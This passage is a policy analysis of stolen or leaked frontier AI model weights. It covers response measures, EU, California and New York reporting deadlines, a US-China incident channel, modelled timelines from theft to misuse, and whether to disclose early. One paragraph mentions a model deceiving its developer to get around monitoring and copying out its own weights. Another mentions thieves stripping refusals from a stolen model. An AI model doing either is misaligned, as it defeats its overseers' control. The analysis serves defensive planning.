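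If the developer shares its files' checksums, model platforms can automatically check every upload against them instead of waiting for notices about individual pages. This works only for unaltered files, so it becomes less useful within days, as people upload compressed versions. After that, a platform would have to compare the weights themselves, which takes longer and needs the developer's help.

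Other developers mainly need to know how the intruder got in. They often share suppliers, such as the contractors and cloud providers involved in the Mythos and Fireworks cases, so the same route may work against several of them. The breached developer can describe the route without saying what the intruder took. A government needs to know more, including what the model can do, because it may have to decide which hospitals or power companies to warn first.

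### Once copies are beyond recall

The developer's main remaining advantage is that it still has the model and usually has far more processors than the thief. A large developer could have thousands of agents search for flaws in the software that attackers are most likely to target, then report those flaws to the people who can fix them. Trusted defenders did this with Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. Writing the fixes and getting users to install them is slower than finding the flaws, so the developer should start with software that many important organisations use and can update quickly.

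Nothing comparable to a software update protects people against a biological weapon. Governments could ask companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers more carefully, and prepare laboratories and hospitals to recognise an outbreak sooner. These precautions take much longer than a few weeks unless most of the work is already done.

Screening by cloud providers would mostly affect criminal groups and do little about a state with its own data centres or a hobbyist with a Mac Studio. Even criminals would attract little suspicion by renting eight H200s, which is an ordinary order. A provider could compare customers' stored files with the developer's checksums, but would miss altered or encrypted copies. Confidential computing, which can stop a provider from reading a customer's model, would also hide a stolen one. Identity checks may work better, because they may delay a group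 by days or weeks while it finds a front company or takes over somebody's account.

Tracing can still identify the person who leaked the model, especially if each internal copy had its own watermark. It can also identify services that offer the model online. Closing such a service would leave the weights in circulation, but it would cut off people who don't have the hardware to run the model themselves.

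### Reporting deadlines

The main laws on advanced AI differ on whether a developer has to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Rules | Does theft alone trigger a report? | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after the developer becomes aware |
| California's SB 53 | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
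| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it |

The EU code is voluntary, but it describes a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has had power to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code covers incidents that a model's "involvement" led to, and it gives the exfiltration of weights as an example. Its glossary defines this as access or transfer by the model itself or "an unauthorised actor", which includes a person copying the file. Access alone is enough, so a developer in Fireworks' position could not wait to report until it knew whether the intruder had taken a usable copy. It would also have to report a suspicion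 that was reasonably likely to be right.

The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents partly open (*EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*). That probably matters more for borderline cases than for a confirmed theft. The first report covers dates, known harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer can note what it doesn't know yet, but must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the stolen model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the first report on that disruption is due within two days.

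*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Both require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply to a theft that could soon hurt somebody but has not yet done so, because that theft isn't a critical safety incident.

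Both laws have one partial exception: a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that copied out its own weights this way, but would not have to report a person who stole the same file.

The injury condition also makes the deadlines hard to apply. A developer would have to know that somebody was hurt and that the stolen model was responsible, but investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used. New York's deadline is stricter than California's because it starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and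 $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs to develop.

### Contact between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

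Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

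Bessent wanted the US and China to be able to warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models. That could help with a public leak, since criminals might use the model against both countries. It would help much less if one government suspected the other of stealing the model, because a warning would reveal that the theft had been noticed, and the reply would be hard to believe. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles, but report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

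In the United States, a federal agency may learn of a theft only if the developer chooses to tell it. California and New York can share incident reports with other authorities, but they will not have a report to share if the theft hasn't hurt anybody.

### Three timelines from loss to misuse

The table below applies the earlier estimates to three invented cases. The mid-sized model has 70 billion weights and is 140 GB, while the frontier model has a trillion weights and is 1 TB. Day 0 is the day somebody posts the weights or, in the secret theft case, the day the thief receives the last file.

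| Moment | Mid-sized model, posted publicly | Frontier model, posted by an insider | Frontier model, taken secretly by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knows | 1 hour to 3 days | 1 hour to 2 days | 14 to 122 days, or never |
| Recall becomes impossible | 20 minutes to 10 hours | 2 hours to 3 days | At once |
| First good run | 1 to 5 days | 3 to 31 days | 1 to 14 days |
| First harmful use | 2 to 96 days | 4 to 100 days | 2 to 97 days |
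| Warning before harmful use | −1 to 96 days | 2 to 100 days | −120 to 83 days, or none |
| EU report due | Probably none | Day 5 to 7 | Day 19 to 127, or never |
| New York report due, if someone is injured | Probably none | Day 7 to 103 | Day 17 to 125, or never |
| California report due, if someone is injured | Probably none | Day 19 to 115 | Day 29 to 137, or never |

The warning time is the time to misuse minus the discovery lag (*M* − *D*). Its lowest value combines the slowest discovery with the fastest misuse, and its highest value combines the fastest discovery with the slowest misuse. The New York and California dates assume that the first harmful use injures somebody and that the developer, once it knows of the theft, immediately learns of its connection to the injury. The actual dates would usually be later.

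#### A mid-sized model posted publicly

The times for recall assume that the first stranger downloads the file at either one gigabit per second or 4 MB/s, the slowest torrent speed in Presser's account of the LLaMA leak. Most of the other figures also come from LLaMA. Meta was still serving the weights through its own link 64 hours after the first post, and people had found good settings by about day five. The shortest time to a good run comes from GLM-5.2, which several companies were hosting the day after its release. The 96-day period ends with the senators' letter about LLaMA, so the first misuse almost certainly came earlier.

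This model probably falls outside all three sets of rules. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its strictest category, and the two states' rules cover only models above 10^26. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

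The developer has little chance of recalling this model. The developer should have checksums ready for model platforms and a test for recognising altered copies, but should spend most of its effort working out whether the model adds anything to what people can already download. If it doesn't, an elaborate response could advertise the files more than it protects anyone.

#### A frontier model posted by an insider

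The developer of the frontier model has more time because its weights take longer to download. If it notices the post within an hour and the first strangers download at only 4 MB/s, it has almost three days before any of them has a complete copy. Removing the source in that time could still prevent the spread if the insider has not used a torrent or sent the file to anyone else, and if the police can find the insider's own copy. If the strangers downloaded at one gigabit per second, the developer would have about an hour.

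The two days for discovery include about a day for the developer to hear of the post and another to download and test the files. The time to a good run is the earlier estimate for a criminal group plus the download time. An AI company could be faster but would be less likely to misuse the model. The longest time to harmful use includes three days for the download, three months to reach a useful scale and a week to remove the refusals. Criminals could profit sooner from malware posing as the leaked files, as they did within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak. The public should therefore be warned about fake downloads before anyone has the real model running.

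The EU report could be due after the first harmful use, and any report in California or New York would come later still. A developer that waited for these deadlines could warn people too late to help. Before any leak, a developer has to decide who can authorise a takedown at night, who will sign the sworn notice and which software makers it will call first. It also needs an up-to-date comparison of its own models with the best open-weight models.

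#### A frontier model taken secretly by a state

The low estimate for discovery is 14 days, Mandiant's median dwell time, and the high estimate is the 122 days that Endigest reports for espionage. Both are rough substitutes because neither directly measures the time from the last file to discovery. The time to a good run comes from the earlier estimates for a state. The estimate of 97 days to harmful use allows three months to reach a useful scale and a week to remove refusals.

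In most combinations of these estimates, the model is already running when the developer learns of the theft. The longest warning, 83 days, requires the developer to discover the theft quickly and the thief to be slow to get the model running. Takedowns and cloud screening would achieve almost nothing in this case. Counter-intelligence agencies could still find out how the theft happened and protect the next model, and software makers could fix flaws that the state had found but not yet used.

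A developer may never detect a theft of its model's weights, so it is safer to start preparing when a dangerous new ability first appears in testing, as if one might already have happened. That means giving defenders early access to each model with such an ability, and agreeing beforehand with the government on who will be told about a suspected theft and over which secure channel.

The companies' safety frameworks are a natural place to write down such decisions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. California requires large developers to explain in theirs how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. The law's definition of these incidents excludes a theft that has not yet injured anyone, so a framework could meet the second requirement without a plan for one.

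### The dispute over early notice

Some developers and officials may prefer to keep a leak quiet at first. People learn from a public warning that the files are real and worth looking for. Even a takedown notice can have this effect, since GitHub publishes every valid notice with personal details removed. A warning may also reveal an unfixed weakness to other attackers, or prompt a thief hoarding the weights to sell them before the police arrive. Early warnings are also sometimes wrong, and attention to a hoax helps criminals spread malware.

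The argument for disclosing a leak early is that defenders can't use the time left to prepare if they don't know about the leak. If the developer of the frontier model posted by an insider spent three weeks investigating before disclosing the leak, the delay could use up all of the warning time under the shortest estimate, two days, and about a fifth of it under the longest, 100 days. Fixing every weakness first may take even longer. At Fireworks, intruders got in again by another route 18 days after the company discovered the first breach.

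Much of the disagreement disappears if the first notice is confidential. The EU code promises to keep reports confidential and does not treat them as admissions of wrongdoing. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Confidential notice still carries risk, because somebody may talk. If a developer tells 20 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the news, the chance that it gets out is 18%.

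The harm from publicity depends on where the copies are. After a public leak it would do little harm, since anyone who wants the files can already find them. If a state has the weights, publicity might lead it to hide its tracks, but staying silent would not get the file back. The objection to publicity is strongest when one insider has the only copy and police are close to recovering it, because publicity could then make a recoverable loss permanent. Even then, the developer can tell the police and a few officials immediately, and set a date for warning others if the search fails.

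EternalBlue is the nearest precedent. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue exploited after learning that its tools were stolen. Microsoft released a fix before the tools were published. The confidential warning gave everyone a chance to protect themselves without showing attackers how to use the exploit, but many computers still lacked the fix when WannaCry struck. Such a warning can get a fix written early, but the people who have to install it also need to hear that it is urgent.
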